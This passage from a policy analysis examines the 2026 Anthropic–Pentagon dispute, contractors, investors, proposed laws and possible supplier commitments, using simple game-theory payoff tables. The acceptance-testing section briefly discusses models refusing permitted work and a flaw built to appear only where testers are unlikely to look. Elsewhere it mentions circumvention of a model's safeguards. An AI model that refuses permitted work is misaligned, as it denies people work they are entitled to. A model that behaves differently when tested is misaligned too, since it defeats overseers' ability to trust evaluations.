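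Warren cited a New York Times report that Pentagon officials hoped the May 1 deals would also push Anthropic to accept "any lawful use." This is the divide-and-conquer strategy from Segal's model, with the holdout approached last. It had not worked by late November, when Anthropic was still fighting its exclusion in court.

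## Whether safety-focused firms have withdrawn from government work

Anthropic has not given up on working with the American government, though it has more reason to than any other AI company. After the Pentagon expelled it, the company kept offering its models to other agencies, including one that belongs to the Pentagon. This is hard to reconcile with the many predictions that punishment will drive technology companies away, although those predictions may still be right about companies that nobody is watching.

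### What Anthropic did after the ban

During the negotiations, Amodei repeatedly offered to help remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems if officials preferred another supplier. But when Hegseth announced the designation, Anthropic publicly replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and promised to sue. Once the formal letter arrived, Anthropic told customers that its scope was narrow and that even military contractors could keep using Claude for anything outside their Pentagon contracts.

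Many civilian agencies had already cut Anthropic off. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP," according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Treasury, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments blocked or suspended Claude, and NASA ended at least some access. Judge Lin's injunction on March 26 suspended the order behind these decisions.

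Mythos then gave the government a reason to resume working with Anthropic. On April 7, the company announced Project Glasswing, a program to make the model available for defense against cyberattacks. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use Mythos, and it later gave government partners access. It also spent what it called substantial resources on securing critical software, at no cost to its national security customers.

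On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Around the same time, news reports said that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and that NASA and the NSA had started using it. NASA had cut off Claude about two months earlier. On April 21, Trump said that Anthropic was shaping up and that a deal with the Pentagon was possible, according to a CNBC report that TechNet cited in its brief.

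Anthropic gave briefings and did some of the work for free, so much of this was not ordinary selling. It may have wanted to win officials over, or to fix software before hackers got a model as good as Mythos. A company with either motive would keep working with the government even after being badly treated.

In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both for all customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Semafor reported that Anthropic had dismissed the White House's concern that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, and that its staff "flocked to DC" once the export controls were in place. The department later lifted the controls.

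The White House's concern was about safeguards, not the Pentagon contract, so the export controls were not clearly coercion. But they show how little a company gains by leaving government work. Anthropic sold the restricted models to ordinary customers, so it would have faced the same controls if it had never sold anything to an agency. In the model of entry, staying out protects a firm only if the government leaves outsiders alone, which a government that regulates AI will not do for any large AI company.

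Anthropic and OpenAI most recently cooperated with the government without selling it anything. They had told it about weaknesses that their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

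The NSA was therefore asking for help from a company that the NSA's parent department calls a supply chain risk. Anthropic gave some of that help but did not promise everything the agency reportedly wanted. It had taken the same approach in February, when it refused two uses of Claude and offered the rest.

### Contractors dropped Claude and kept the Pentagon

No AI firm or defense startup has been publicly identified in the case as quitting government work over the dispute. TechNet and the three other trade associations that supported Anthropic in court would have had good reason to mention such a company, but they named none, and neither did Judge Lin in her account of the undisputed facts. This is only weak evidence that no company quit, because one that fears retaliation would not want its name in a court filing. Eight companies, meanwhile, signed up for classified work within ten weeks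 of the ban.

The associations wrote in their April 22 brief that the government's actions had left "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray." They gave no numbers and did not say whose partnerships had frozen. The rest of the brief describes contractors rebuilding their products without Claude to keep their Pentagon contracts, rather than withdrawing from government work. Anthropic's partner on the Food and Drug Administration contract did the same when it switched to a competing model.

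Leaving Anthropic was difficult for contractors. A Pentagon memo on March 6 gave them 180 days to certify in writing that they had complied with the ban, but TechNet's members said that officials often wanted them to start within days or weeks. Contractors had used Claude to write code throughout their products, and many could not tell which lines came from it. Some found no good substitute for certain tasks, and in some cases a replacement would take at least six months to develop. The memo prohibited waivers and allowed temporary exemptions only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances."

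These costs fell on any contractor that used Claude, however careful the contractor was, so they do not directly favor less safety-minded firms. They may do so indirectly, because a contractor that has just spent six months removing one model will consider political risk when it chooses the next, and may avoid AI companies that seem likely to refuse government requests. Careful AI companies could then lose government work without deciding to leave it, because other businesses stop building on their models.

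### What workers and trade groups predicted

In a 2020 survey by researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, most of the American AI professionals who responded felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects. They were more willing to work on projects with humanitarian uses. The researchers were testing the impression, left by Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018, that AI workers dislike the military. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it came before today's chatbots and before the government had punished an AI company. It also covered only what individuals would work on, not which contracts their employers would sign.

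In the Anthropic case, 38 employees of major AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own brief. They warned that the punishment would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology and its potential for catastrophic misuse. These employees volunteered, so they are not a representative sample of AI workers, and they predicted that people would stop speaking up, not that they would leave. A company can keep selling to the Pentagon after its staff stop voicing doubts, and to an outsider the staff may appear to have none.

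The trade associations came closer to predicting exits when they forecast that companies would "rationally recalculate." But they also told the court that many of their members "proudly sell" to the Pentagon, and companies that recalculate could just as easily raise their prices or hire more lawyers as leave.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), like any such filing, had to describe the risks to the company's business. These take up about 94 of roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warned that the fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay buying, not buy at all, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

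Anthropic also told investors that its views could make it a target. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic nevertheless said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy. In an earlier version of the prospectus, it had told investors that selling to agencies carried extra risks, including a change in the government's opinion of the company. It would have had less need to give that warning if it planned to stop selling to agencies.

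Companies list possible harms partly so that shareholders cannot later complain that they weren't told, so these warnings are not forecasts. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that government contractors in particular do this routinely. The filing is still a useful check on what Anthropic said in court, where it had a reason to make its losses look large, because a company selling shares would like them to look small. Anthropic told investors only that it "may experience material revenue losses," which is much vaguer than the billions in losses it had predicted to Judge Lin, though her injunction had blocked most of the measures by the time of the filing.

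Investors may push companies to yield. Some contacted Anthropic with worries soon after the ban. During the export dispute in June, Semafor pointed out that it is hard to sell shares in a company worth nearly $1 trillion when one of its main products is off the market. Investors who see this might want the next AI company to accept "any lawful use" to avoid the same fight, which would be a terms effect.

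Anthropic's new shareholders will have little power to make the company accept a valuable contract or end a costly dispute. The founders' special share will carry 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can generally choose most of the directors. An AI company with an ordinary board would find it harder to resist shareholder pressure.

### How customers reacted to OpenAI's deal

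The number of Americans who deleted the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before on Saturday, February 28, the day after OpenAI's Pentagon deal became public. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) attributes the figure to Sensor Tower, a market research firm. The typical day-to-day change over the previous 30 days had been 9%.

A 295% rise means about four times as many people deleted the ChatGPT app on Saturday as on Friday. The reports don't give the number of deletions, so the rise doesn't show that a large share of users left. ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide, according to the marketing site ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*. The 295% figure also covers only one day, so it doesn't show how long the anger lasted or how many people later reinstalled the app.

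ChatGPT downloads changed much less. They rose 14% on Friday, before the news, then fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. That left them about 1% below Thursday's level on Saturday and 6% below it on Sunday. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Claude passed ChatGPT in American phone app downloads that week for the first time.

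After the backlash, Altman wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and announced that he would amend the agreement to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. He also called the government's exclusion of Anthropic a "very bad decision." OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened the surveillance clause on March 2. The timing suggests that pressure from customers and staff helped, although OpenAI might have noticed the first version's weakness on its own. OpenAI kept the contract and the "all lawful purposes" term.

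### How customers and staff can change a firm's choice

Customers and workers can leave a firm that drops its restrictions under government pressure, which increases what the firm loses by yielding. They can also buy from and work for a firm that keeps its restrictions, which reduces what it loses by refusing.

These two kinds of pressure can have opposite effects on who does government work. In the earlier example, each firm had a margin of 20 and a 50% chance of facing the demand. Refusing cost 60, while yielding cost the strict firm 100 and the middle firm 30. Now suppose that new customers and better recruits reward any firm that refuses:

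| Reward for refusing | Net cost of refusing | Strict firm | Middle firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | Stays out | Enters and would yield |
| 25 | 35 | Enters and would refuse | Enters and would yield |
| 35 | 25 | Enters and would refuse | Enters and would refuse |

A reward of 25 brings the strict firm back into government work, and a reward of 35 also leads the middle firm to keep its restrictions.

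A boycott of firms that yield can instead keep the middle firm out of government work. Suppose there is no reward for refusing, but the boycott raises the middle firm's cost of yielding from 30 to 65. The firm would now rather refuse, at a cost of 60, but its expected payoff from entering is then 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10. It therefore keeps its restrictions but stays out, which leaves the work to the firm with no restrictions. People who want careful firms to serve the government would do better to reward those that refuse than only to punish those that yield.

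The reward has to be much larger if the government is certain to make its demand, as it is for Pentagon work under Hegseth's memorandum. The strict firm must then lose less than 20 by refusing, so the reward would have to be more than 40.

Anthropic seems to have received some reward. It gained downloads, and Semafor reported that most of the company's conflicts with Washington had improved its reputation among the engineers it was trying to hire. Good engineers are scarce, so the better reputation may be worth more to an AI company than a week of extra downloads, but nobody has published a figure for the value of either.

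Rewards can also make a refusal look insincere. In his memo, Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations "for Anthropic's own public relations," and officials will find that easier to believe if refusing brings in customers. Customers may also reward the wrong firm, since few of the people who deleted an app could have judged who was right. Amodei reportedly told his employees that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater," while OpenAI claimed that its agreement protected its red lines better than Anthropic's had.

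### The firms that never apply

Companies' actions so far are better evidence than people's predictions, because companies that stay or leave face the consequences if they are wrong. So far, companies have cooperated selectively. Anthropic refused certain uses but kept working with agencies that were willing to work with it, and contractors stopped using Claude to keep their contracts. But most of these companies had already invested in government work, and hold-up theory predicts that the companies governments lose will be those that have not.

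Companies that decide not to seek government work leave almost no trace. Public procurement records list the contracts that agencies award and seldom name the losing bidders. A startup whose founders chose to sell only to hospitals and banks would not appear in them. The founders would also have little reason to announce their decision, since they might want government work under a later administration.

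Researchers could detect some of the missing firms from data on bids. Suppose an average of ten companies bid on each AI contract before February 2026, and ten on each contract for ordinary software. Afterward, the averages are six and nine. The drop of one in ordinary software suggests that AI contracts would have lost about one bidder anyway, leaving a drop of three to explain. Researchers would then need to check whether the missing bidders had published safety frameworks or submitted their models to outside testing. If they were no more careful than the companies that kept bidding, the government would have fewer suppliers but not necessarily less careful ones.

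Such a study would also have to separate the effect of the punishment from that of the "any lawful use" term, which Hegseth had introduced seven weeks earlier. Civilian agencies offer a better test than the Pentagon because Trump's ban applied to them but Hegseth's memorandum did not. If safety-focused AI companies stopped bidding for civilian work too, fear of punishment would be a more likely explanation than dislike of the Pentagon's terms.

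A survey could reach companies that never bid if researchers drew the sample from companies that have published safety frameworks or raised money to build AI models. Hyatt and Everhart's survey asked former contractors why they had left, so it would have missed firms that never had a contract. Researchers would have to promise confidentiality and ask both when and why each company decided against government work, since a decision made in 2025 cannot be a response to the ban.

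The Pentagon knows which AI companies it approached and which of them refused, and Warren asked Hegseth to disclose this. Job advertisements are another source, and they are public. A company that plans to do classified work needs staff with security clearances, so if it stopped advertising for them after February 2026, it may have changed its plans.

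## Commitments a government could make

Some firms might start or resume government work if the government promised not to punish them for refusing a demand. But a government's promise is harder to believe than a company's, because a government can change the law that a court would use to enforce it. To make a credible commitment, a government has to give someone else the power to stop it from breaking its promise or to penalize it if it does.

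### How England's kings became better borrowers

*Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast, describes how England made its promises to lenders believable. In the 17th century, the Stuart kings forced wealthy subjects to lend them money and often repaid it late or not at all. In 1672 Charles II suspended payments on more than £1 million that he owed, mostly to bankers. The lenders could do little, because the king could dismiss judges and dissolve Parliament.

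After the revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes and lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Many lenders had seats or allies in Parliament, so a king who wanted to default needed the agreement of people a default would hurt. The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

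Lenders may have come to trust the government more slowly than this suggests. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that Britain's borrowing costs stayed high for decades after the revolution and rose during wars. Companies might also not trust a new law protecting AI suppliers until it had held up in a few disputes.

North and Weingast recognized that promises are weakest in wartime, because a ruler fighting for survival cares less about what future lenders will think. A government also has the best reasons to change its plans during a war. In *United States v. Corliss Steam-Engine Company* (1875), the Supreme Court upheld the Navy's power to stop work on machinery and settle with the manufacturer. It reasoned that ships and weapons improve so fast that the Navy must be able to abandon old orders. The same reasoning would apply to AI models, which improve much faster than steam engines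 did.

In England, however, Parliament's control over the debt left the king able to wage war and helped him borrow enough to fight France for years. A useful commitment to AI suppliers would likewise leave the government free to change what it buys and limit only what it can do to the seller.

### What suppliers can already rely on

Almost every standard federal contract lets the government end it at any time, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. This is called termination for convenience. For commercial products, the government pays the supplier the percentage of the price that equals the percentage of work completed, plus reasonable charges that result from the termination. If an agency ends a $100 million contract when the supplier has done 30% of the work and has to spend $5 million winding down, the agency pays about $35 million. The supplier loses the profit it expected on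 the other $70 million.

Ending the relationship through ordinary channels can hurt a firm that planned to recover the cost of a secure model from later payments, but it does not harm the firm's other customers. In the earlier model, it keeps *L*, the firm's loss from refusing the government's demand, at 10. Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* notes that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic this way.

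The standard terms for commercial products also require both sides to agree in writing to any change. In most other federal contracts, the government can order changes within the general scope of the work and settle the price afterward. Under the commercial terms, an agency cannot delete a usage restriction on its own, but it can ask the supplier to delete it and end the contract if the supplier refuses. Many of the standard rules do not apply to agreements such as OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon award, so the protections in those agreements depend on what the parties negotiated.

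Congress can also pass a law that overrides a contract, and the Supreme Court considered this in *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy institutions to take over failing ones. In return, the regulators promised the buyers they could count an accounting asset called supervisory goodwill toward their required capital. In 1989 Congress largely ended this treatment. The three institutions in the case fell short of the capital rules, and regulators seized two of them.

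The Court ruled that the government had broken its contracts. Congress could still change the banking rules, but the government owed damages to the companies it had promised to protect from such a change. This is the kind of commitment North and Weingast described, because breaking the promise costs the government money.

*Winstar* would give an AI supplier only modest protection. The government usually owes nothing when a general law happens to interfere with a contract, and a law that imposed the same terms on every AI vendor might count as general. Damages would also be small if the government could have ended the contract for convenience. The money also comes late, as it did for Glendale Federal, the one institution in the case that survived. It first won about $909 million, but after an appeal it got about $381 million, more than a decade after the law changed.

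The First Amendment also gives contractors some protection against retaliation for their speech. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a county in Kansas and publicly criticized its commissioners, who then ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that a government generally may not end a contract in retaliation for the contractor's speech about public matters. A government can still win by showing that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its interests as a buyer outweigh the contractor's speech. The Court did not decide whether companies seeking their first contract have the same protection, and hold-up theory predicts that those are the firms a government is most likely to lose.

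In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that a New York regulator had pushed insurers to stop dealing with it because of its views. A unanimous Supreme Court let the claim proceed, ruling that officials cannot coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic looks much like what the NRA alleged.

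These cases protect a company that speaks, but may not protect one that quietly refuses a contract term. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), in its brief supporting Anthropic, accepted that the government may decline to contract with a company that cannot meet its terms. A punished firm therefore has to prove why officials acted, and two courts have disagreed about why they did in Anthropic's case.

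### Limiting the power to exclude

A law could make the government's motive for excluding a company easier to police by banning exclusion as a response to a contract dispute. Representative George Whitesides of California proposed such a ban in an amendment to the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. The amendment, which the House Armed Services Committee (2026) published with its June markup, would rewrite § 3252, the narrower of the two supply chain laws that Hegseth used.

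The Pentagon would have to warn an American supplier that it was considering exclusion, give it an unclassified summary of the reasons, and allow it 30 days to respond. It could not use § 3252 to exclude the supplier for refusing to renegotiate a contract or to sign one on terms an official had proposed. The secretary could skip the warning if an imminent threat to national security required immediate action, but would have to explain this to Congress and notify the supplier within three days. The ban on excluding a supplier for refusing terms would still apply in such an emergency.

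The amendment fits the February dispute closely, but it leaves a large gap because it does not change § 4713, the broader law under which the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion. An official who could no longer use § 3252 could use § 4713 instead. The amendment also would not restrict a president who tells civilian agencies to stop using a product, or a secretary who threatens to use the Defense Production Act.

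The committee took up the amendment on June 4 as part of a package of 44 amendments. The Alliance for American Manufacturing has since discussed a shipbuilding amendment from the same package as part of the bill, which suggests that the committee adopted the package. Whitesides's text could still be dropped before the bill becomes law.

Congress could also limit the supply chain laws to hostile actors. H.R. 9597, a bill that reached the House floor in November 2024, would have changed the rules of the council that coordinates supply chain security across the government (Congressional Record, 2024). The bill defined a "source of concern" by its ties to a foreign adversary. If Congress put a similar test into § 4713, an American company with no such ties could not be excluded under that law. But the test would also protect a domestic supplier that planned to sabotage its product, so it would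 need an exception for deliberate sabotage.

Representative Sam Liccardo offered a broader amendment to the Defense Production Act that would have barred federal agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology. It failed in committee. Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* quotes an opponent who thought it unwise to address the question in this amendment before Congress had worked out its approach to AI.

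Any such ban has to let the government stop buying from a company. If a company could call every lost contract retaliation, agencies would keep poor suppliers to avoid lawsuits, and they could not easily replace a supplier that restricted its product. Whitesides's version mostly avoids this problem because it limits exclusions under § 3252, not ordinary purchasing decisions. The Pentagon could still let a contract lapse and choose a competitor that accepts "any lawful use."

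### Settling permitted uses by law

Congress could also set legal limits on what the military may do with AI. A new limit would narrow the "any lawful use" term without changing the contract. Every supplier would work under the same limit, and officials could not remove it by playing one company against another. The limit would also apply to downloaded models, whose suppliers cannot see how customers use them.

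Pentagon policy cannot do this as reliably. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out that the Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons at any time without a vote in Congress. The directive also leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined.

The most advanced proposal is in the Senate's version of the defense authorization bill, S. 4784, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. It draws largely on the Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act, which Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced two days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would:

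- keep the requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and put it into law
- require that operators can supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and stop it
- require records of how the system selected its targets
- require tests in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts
- create a database of failures and near misses
- forbid the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

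The draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association considers this protection less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. Specificity matters here because of the incidental surveillance that Warren asked Hegseth about.

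The draft would come closer to settling the surveillance dispute than the weapons dispute. It largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy. A company that thinks Claude is too unreliable for such weapons might be satisfied by the testing rules if the tests were good, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the office responsible for testing by two-thirds. A company that opposes the weapons on principle would still object.

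The Senate draft would go further than Anthropic's restrictions in one respect. Clark, a defense analyst, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the draft would require governance of AI tools that help people plan strikes, as well as of autonomous weapons. According to Amodei's account of the Minab strike, Anthropic's red lines do not cover such tools when a human makes the final decision.

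Other senators proposed stricter limits. Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, introduced on June 2, would bar the Pentagon from most fully autonomous weapons and from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would give a human commander the final say over autonomous weapons and protect whistleblowers, Gizmodo reported. Whistleblowers would matter for enforcement because suppliers and voters can rarely see what happens on a classified network. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, from March, would prohibit three military uses of AI, including nuclear launch. Congress had not passed any of these bills separately by the fall, and the defense bill remained their most likely route to passage.

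### Rules that push the other way

While Congress debated these limits, a presidential memorandum in June required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

The rule responds to a reasonable fear, since a commander cannot plan around a model that might change overnight. It could also make officials less tempted to punish suppliers, because they have less need for threats if they know a model will keep working. But it weakens a supplier's main defense against a broken promise, which is to withdraw. OpenAI, for example, may find it harder to update its filters if officials treat a new filter as a modification.

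Federal rules in development could matter even more. They would require AI vendors to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. Hegseth's "any lawful use" memorandum applies only to the Pentagon, so a firm that restricts how its models are used can still sell to civilian agencies. A government-wide clause would close off that market too. It would not be coercion, but it would extend the Pentagon's demanding terms to civilian agencies, including those that run hospitals and parks.

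### What would bring the strict firm back

In the entry model, *p* is the probability that the government makes its demand. With a margin of 20 and *p* at 50%, the strict firm enters only if *L* is below 40. With the same margin and *L* at 60, it enters only if *p* is below one third.

Limits on exclusion lower *L*. Suppose a reform cuts the chance that the government attacks the firm's other business from 100% to 30%. The expected cost of refusing falls from 60 to 25:

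L = 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 25

With a 50% chance of the demand, the strict firm expects 20 − 0.5 × 25 = 7.5 from entering, so it enters. The middle firm would lose 30 by yielding, so it also prefers to refuse and keep its restrictions. Limiting the punishment therefore prevents both the composition effect and the terms effect.

Such a law is not enough if the demand is certain, as it is for Pentagon work under Hegseth's memorandum. The strict firm would then expect 20 − 25 = −5 and stay out. The chance of an attack would have to fall below 20%, which would be hard to achieve with a law that officials might evade by using a different one.

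The most direct way to lower *p* is to withdraw the memorandum, which Hegseth could do without Congress. This would be a weak commitment, because he or his successor could reissue it. The rule that both sides must agree to changes lowers *p* a little during a contract, since officials may not bother to ask for changes they cannot impose.

Limits on use instead reduce what the firm loses by yielding. Suppose that 70 of the 100 the strict firm would lose by yielding comes from the risk of domestic surveillance and 30 from autonomous weapons. If a law bans the surveillance, the firm loses only 30 by accepting "any lawful use". It then enters even if it would lose 60 by refusing, because its expected payoff is 20 − 0.5 × 30 = 5. But if the demand comes, it will give up its weapons restriction. A law that covers only one of the two disputed uses can thus replace a composition effect with a terms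 effect. If the law covers both uses to the firm's satisfaction, the firm loses nothing by accepting the term and the dispute ends.

| Measure | Status | Effect on the strict firm |
|---|---|---|
| Termination for convenience | In force | Keeps *L* at 10 if officials do nothing else |
| Both sides must agree to changes | In force for standard commercial contracts | Lowers *p* slightly |
| *Umbehr* and *Vullo* | In force | Lower *L* if the firm can prove retaliation for speech |
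| Whitesides amendment | Before the House committee in June | Lowers *L*, but only under § 3252 |
| Foreign-adversary test | In a 2024 House bill | Would lower *L* if added to § 4713 |
| Liccardo amendment | Failed in committee | Would have lowered *L* at every agency |
| Senate limits on use | Approved by the Senate committee in June | Reduce the cost of yielding, mainly on surveillance |
| Government-wide rights clause | In development | Raises *p* at civilian agencies |

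A government that wants to work with strict firms would do well to adopt limits on both exclusion and use. A surveillance ban does not protect a company that officials dislike for some other reason, and a company that is safe from punishment may still lose its contract to a rival with no restrictions.

### Courts in wartime and a divided Congress

A law helps a supplier only if judges will enforce it, and judges are reluctant to overrule military decisions during a war. The D.C. Circuit showed this reluctance in April when it refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion. At oral argument in May, Judge Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach," but Judge Rao seemed to agree with the government that courts should not second-guess the Pentagon's view of a security risk, as the Yale Journal on Regulation reported. Whitesides's emergency exception leaves room for the same deference,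 because in wartime a secretary can describe many threats as imminent.

A clear ban leaves judges fewer questions on which to defer to the government than a law that uses words like "risk" and "necessary." A court can find that an official excluded a company for refusing to sign a contract without assessing a military threat, at least if the official states that reason, as Hegseth did, but future officials may not state it.

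Congress may not pass any of these limits. NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down* reported that Republicans in Congress largely stayed out of the dispute in March, though some worried about American competitiveness. But Republicans on the Senate committee were willing to regulate how the military uses AI, which they can do without taking Anthropic's side. Just Security judged the defense bill increasingly likely to include substantive measures on military AI.

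The House passed its version of the bill by only 216 to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). It also attached the SAVE America Act, a contested voter-eligibility measure unrelated to AI (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*). By mid-October, the Senate's version had passed only in committee. The two chambers have to agree on one text, and then the president, whose officials it would restrain, has to sign it, or Congress has to override his veto. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

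## Commitments suppliers could make

AI suppliers can make some commitments while Congress decides what to do. A supplier acting alone can promise in its government contract that its model will keep working, unchanged, when troops need it. Suppliers can also try to agree not to take over the work of a rival the government has punished, but antitrust law may forbid such an agreement.

### Keeping the model running

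Fixed delivery is the simplest protection against a sudden shutdown. The supplier hands over a finished copy of the model, the government installs it on its own network, and the supplier cannot access it afterward. The Pentagon already had Claude on these terms.

Fixed delivery has drawbacks for both sides. The supplier cannot easily fix a bug or correct harmful behavior in a model it cannot reach, as DevX's *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable* notes. A supplier that gives up access to reassure the Pentagon also cannot see whether the customer respects its restrictions. OpenAI instead runs its models in the cloud so that it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. One compromise is to keep usage records on the classified network for a cleared inspector to read, though the supplier then has to trust the inspector.

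A model that the supplier cannot access may still refuse requests, because it learned to do so in training. The Intercept (2026) obtained documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version of its model with "minimal refusal rates."

Acceptance testing lets the two sides settle such matters before the model goes into service. They agree on a set of tasks, and the government accepts the model only if it does them well enough and rarely refuses permitted work. The Pentagon already tests Claude. An independent evaluator would help when the government distrusts the supplier and the supplier suspects the government of looking for an excuse.

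Tests can put an upper bound on the likely failure rate but cannot prove that it is zero. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, that bound is about one failure in 1,000 similar tasks. Such a result is little evidence against sabotage, because a supplier that wanted to hide a flaw would make it appear only in a situation the testers were unlikely to try.

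A guaranteed transition period deals with the risk that the supplier withdraws. Before the February deadline, thezvi (2026) proposed in *Anthropic and the Department of War* that the Pentagon end the contract only after arranging a smooth handover to a competitor. ASIS International reported that removing Claude would probably take at least three months, partly because operators would have to check that the replacement worked as the military expected. Trump allowed six months, and according to Michael, the classified work needed about seven.

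In the earlier hold-up example, an agency would not rebuild its operations around one model if the supplier could do enough damage by leaving suddenly. A long enough transition period makes rebuilding worthwhile again. But the supplier may have to support a war it opposes during that period, so it will want its restrictions to stay in force until the transition ends.

Escrow means leaving a copy of the model's weights with a neutral agent, who releases it to the government only after an agreed event, such as the supplier's bankruptcy or an unannounced shutdown. This adds little to fixed delivery, since the government already has a copy. It would help more with a cloud model such as OpenAI's, but the released copy would run without the company's filters, which would weaken the company's red lines. The agent would also need to protect the weights well against theft, and the two sides could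 disagree about whether the agreed event had happened.

The Pentagon also objected to having to call Anthropic for an exception in the middle of an operation. A contract could list exceptions in advance, such as defending a ship against missiles that arrive too fast for a human to approve each shot. A commander could use a listed exception immediately, record the reason and report it to an agreed reviewer within a few days.

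No list of restrictions covers every case, so someone has to decide the rest. The Pentagon's last offer to Anthropic included some of the company's own language, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Anthropic thought the department could still set the restrictions aside whenever it considered this necessary, in which case they would hardly bind it.

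### How many firms would have to hold out

Medieval guilds needed most of their merchants to respect a boycott, but a 1983 boycott by lawyers in Washington, D.C., worked without complete unity. About 100 private lawyers handled most of the city's court-appointed work for poor defendants. That September, about 90% of them stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The few who kept working soon had more cases than they could handle, and the city gave in within about two weeks, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990).

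AI companies would need to be more united than the lawyers, because a single company with enough computing power can run many copies of its model, while a lawyer can take only so many cases. If four companies have adequate models and each independently has an 80% chance of holding out, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. That chance falls to zero if one of them has no restrictions to defend.

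In 2026, only one of the Pentagon's four AI suppliers, Anthropic, held out.

Even when only some suppliers refuse a demand, the government may have to accept a worse model to get what it wants. Suppose an agency values the best model at 100, another careful firm's model at 90 and an unrestricted firm's model at 60. The agency loses 10 by switching if only the best supplier refuses, but it loses 40 if both careful firms refuse, and it may then decide the looser term is not worth it. This leverage disappears as the unrestricted firm's model catches up.

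### Pledges, shared terms and court briefs

On February 27, Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, and that night OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. His statement had looked like the start of a common front, and OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) noted that it could complicate the Pentagon's efforts to replace Anthropic. OpenAI could say it had kept its red lines, but the statement had not stopped it from taking the work.

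OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle with Anthropic. Altman was still pressing for this several days later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A Pentagon official replied that the department was always willing to have a reasonable discussion, but "Anthropic didn't want to do that."

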